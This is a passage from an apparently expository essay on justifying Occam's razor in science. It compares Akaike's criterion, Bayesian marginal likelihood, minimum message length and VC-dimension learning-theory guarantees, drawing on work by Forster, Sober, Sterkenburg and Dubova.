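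According to Myrvold and Harper, Forster agrees that Akaike's theorem covers only repetitions of the same experiment. They think scientists can justify extrapolation another way. Under Newton's theory, each planet's orbit measures the Sun's pull. When scaled to seven times the Earth's distance from the Sun, the accelerations of the six planets range from 0.8055 to 0.8120 Earth distances per year squared. These six separate measurements of one quantity agree to within 1%, which is a reason to trust the law at distances between and beyond the planets. The quartic's coefficients do not correspond to any physical quantity that other evidence could check.

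This is a decisive objection to using AIC to explain the preference for Copernicus or Newton. The argument from predictive accuracy still holds when Forster and Sober's first premise is true, that is, when the next data come from the same source under the same conditions.

### An automatic razor and an added one

Forster and Sober also used Popper's nesting argument against Bayesian accounts of simplicity. The family of parabolas contains the family of lines, so no data can make the family of lines more probable. Akaike's criterion avoids this problem because it compares the forecasts of two fitted curves.

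A Bayesian can reply by counting only curves with a bend as parabolas, but then has to set aside some prior probability for a straight line before looking at the data. A smooth prior over all possible bends gives probability zero to a bend of exactly zero, and no data can raise that probability.

Wrinch and Jeffreys did this deliberately. Later Bayesians argued that an added razor is unnecessary because the marginal likelihood already penalizes complexity. In a 2026 review, Fowlie agrees with the statistician Radford Neal, who wrote in 1996 that Bayesians need not worry about Occam's razor because their calculations already apply it wherever it is valid.

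Jaynes found that Bayes' theorem usually favours the simpler hypothesis if that hypothesis can already accommodate the data, but that it is easy to invent cases where it does the opposite. He wrote that "our conclusions depend crucially on the prior information". In Fowlie's falling-ball example, for instance, a narrow prior on the cubic term removes the complexity penalty. Fowlie adds that someone who strongly believed that gravity changes over time should favour the cubic law through the prior odds.

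The automatic razor makes an explicit penalty on parameters unnecessary, but prior odds are still needed. After seven heads in ten tosses, someone who began at even odds is 56% confident that the coin is fair, while someone who began at 10% is only 12.5% confident. Even odds are also a choice, and they are generous to the fair-coin hypothesis because they put half the probability on a single exact value.

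In one respect, any prior must eventually favour simplicity. If a scientist gives some probability to each of the infinitely many polynomial families, from lines upwards, those probabilities must shrink towards zero as the degree rises, because they add up to one. But this does not constrain the first few families, so the scientist can give half the probability to cubics and a thousandth to lines.

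The Bayesian calculation is the only one here that addresses whether a simpler theory is more likely to be *true*. It shows how data should change confidence in a simple theory that already had some prior probability. It does not show that simple theories deserve more confidence at the start, a claim Swinburne defends as a basic principle.

### Simplicity in which language?

A theory may be simple in one notation and complicated in another. Kepler's third law is a curve when we plot periods against distances, but a straight line when we plot their logarithms. Sterkenburg credits Kieseppä with the general point that any measure of how wiggly a single curve looks depends on the choice of coordinates. Parameter counts can also depend on notation, since y = (a + b)x is written with two parameters but describes the same lines through the origin as y = ax.

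AIC can meet part of this objection. In a well-behaved model, k is the number of independent directions in which the predictions can change, and rewriting the model with different parameters does not alter it. AIC also assigns its penalty to a family rather than to a single curve, so the penalty does not depend on which curves look simple. The choice of families is harder to defend. An analyst who lists only polynomials in distance will never consider Kepler's law. Myrvold and Harper treat this as a main reason why AIC cannot be the whole of scientific method, since its success depends on a good choice of families beforehand.

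Forster raised a version of the same objection against Bayesians, that the "most probable" value of a parameter depends on the notation. Suppose a Bayesian starts with a flat prior on the chance of heads and sees seven heads in ten tosses. The posterior density peaks at 0.7. If the Bayesian expresses the same beliefs in log odds, the density peaks at a value corresponding to a chance of 0.667.

Dowe and colleagues answer with the minimum message length method. They show that changing a model's parameters alters neither the message length nor the chosen theory, provided the analyst converts the prior to match. They also reject Forster's view of the purpose of science, arguing that finding the most probable theory is at least as important as prediction, and that a probable theory will usually predict well too. They add that message lengths can be used to compare models whose parameters are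 not real numbers, which AIC cannot do.

This answers the objection about notation, but it doesn't independently support the claim that simple theories are more probable. The first part of a message, which states the theory, is short when the sender and receiver have agreed on a short code for that theory. Dowe and colleagues advise giving short codes to theories that people find plausible, so a short first part reflects an earlier judgement that the theory is plausible. A physicist and a biologist might reasonably assign codes differently. Francis Crick, whom Fowlie quotes, warned that Occam's razor is useful in physics but can be "a very dangerous implement in biology".

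### Guarantees from learning theory

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has tried to justify a preference for simplicity without using a prior or assuming that any candidate is true. He uses statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind much of machine learning. In this theory, a learner uses labelled examples to choose a rule for sorting new cases into two classes, such as photographs that do or do not show a sea bass.

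The theory measures a set of rules by its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest collection of cases that the set can label in every possible way. It measures flexibility directly. The rules based on y = sin(θx) have one parameter but an infinite VC dimension. If the dimension d is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's error rate on new cases lies within

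c √[(d − log δ)/m]

of its error rate on the m examples, where c is a constant. If d is infinite, no such guarantee exists.

Sterkenburg drew a "core argument" from this in 2025. A learner should want a guarantee that performance on the examples indicates performance on new cases, and only sets of rules with limited flexibility provide one, so the learner should keep the set simple. Sterkenburg concedes that this advice has limited use. Taken to the extreme, it recommends a set with one rule, which leaves nothing to learn, and modern machine learning relies on very flexible sets.

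The 2026 paper therefore defends trading fit for simplicity during learning. The learner divides a large set into a sequence of smaller ones, gives the n-th a weight wₙ, with weights that add up to no more than one, and then picks the rule with the lowest total of error on the examples and a penalty proportional to

√[(dₙ − log wₙ − log δ)/m]

One objection is that this helps only if the truth lies early in the sequence. Sterkenburg discusses a 2022 paper by Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues, who found that the penalised method had the better guarantee when the truth was simple, and the unpenalised method did when the truth was complex. Norton thinks a preference for simplicity is always an assumption of this kind about the subject matter.

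Sterkenburg replies that the gains and losses are unequal. For 100 nested sets with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, equal weights and δ = 0.05, the table compares the margin of error in the penalised method's guarantee with the margin for choosing the best-fitting rule from the largest set.

| VC dimension of the smallest set containing the best rule | Margin, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
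| 25 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.75 |
| 75 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

Expecting a simple rule widens the margin by 2% if the learner is wrong, but may cut it by more than half if the learner is right. If the penalised method returns a rule with many errors, or one from far along the sequence, the learner has reason to rethink the choice of sets. Preferring simplicity can therefore be a sensible strategy whether or not the world is simple.

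These guarantees from learning theory hold at any sample size and for any source of data, provided the cases are independent and come from the same source. AIC's general derivation relies on large samples and on a model that is close to the truth. But AIC estimates the average optimism, while learning theory gives an upper limit that covers the worst case and is often far too pessimistic. Four times as much data only halves this limit, but it cuts AIC's penalty per data point to a quarter.

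Sterkenburg acknowledges a gap in the argument. The paper proves that choosing the best-fitting rule from a set with infinite VC dimension cannot provide even the weaker kind of guarantee. But it does not prove that every successful method must penalise complexity, and cross-validation may be an exception, which recalls Belot's objection.

The guarantees also let the learner choose the order of the sets. A set of ten extremely wiggly curves has a small VC dimension and could come first. The argument therefore gives a good reason to put small sets before large ones, but no reason to prefer lines to parabolas as such. Its conclusion is about prediction and holds only if the learner fixes the sequence before seeing the data. Here too, the guarantees don't cover an analyst who builds a one-member family around the best fit.

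### Few parts or few possibilities

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for two properties. Dubova and colleagues call a model parsimonious *by constraints* if it can match only a few patterns of data, and parsimonious *by components* if it contains few meaningful parts, such as causes, variables or mechanisms. The two often go together. For example, adding a variable to a regression adds a part and lets the model match more patterns, because the analyst can adjust the new coefficient.

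A model with many parts can still be inflexible if those parts are neither adjustable nor uncertain. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. It has many theoretical components, but its predictions are so precise that few results could agree with it. In contrast, a sine curve with one adjustable parameter has only one part but can match almost anything.

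All the statistical criteria measure how much a theory restricts the data, even when they appear to count its parts. AIC deducts nothing for a component whose value the theory fixes in advance, so adding 100 fixed components does not change a theory's penalty. The marginal likelihood and the VC dimension do not count such components either. The predictive arguments therefore give no reason to prefer a theory with fewer causes or kinds of thing if both theories restrict the data equally. Yet William of Ockham's sentence about plurality expresses that preference, which is also arguably a large part of the appeal of Copernicus's system.

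Counting components also requires judgement. Dubova and colleagues note that scientists have to decide how abstract a component may be, and whether to assess a model before or after fitting it. Whether tight constraints are preferable depends on what people already know. A sensible starting assumption for an untested drug is that it has no effect. Aspirin has known effects on the body, so the less parsimonious assumption that it has several side effects may be more reasonable.

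The case for theories with few components rests mainly on the preferences and cognitive limits of the people who use them. Dubova and colleagues cite studies in which people without scientific training preferred explanations with fewer causes, and others that trace the preference for parsimony to limits on how well humans can understand, use and communicate explanations. These findings support the claim that simpler theories are easier to work with. They also suggest why a theory with few components might seem more likely to be true even when the data do not favour it.
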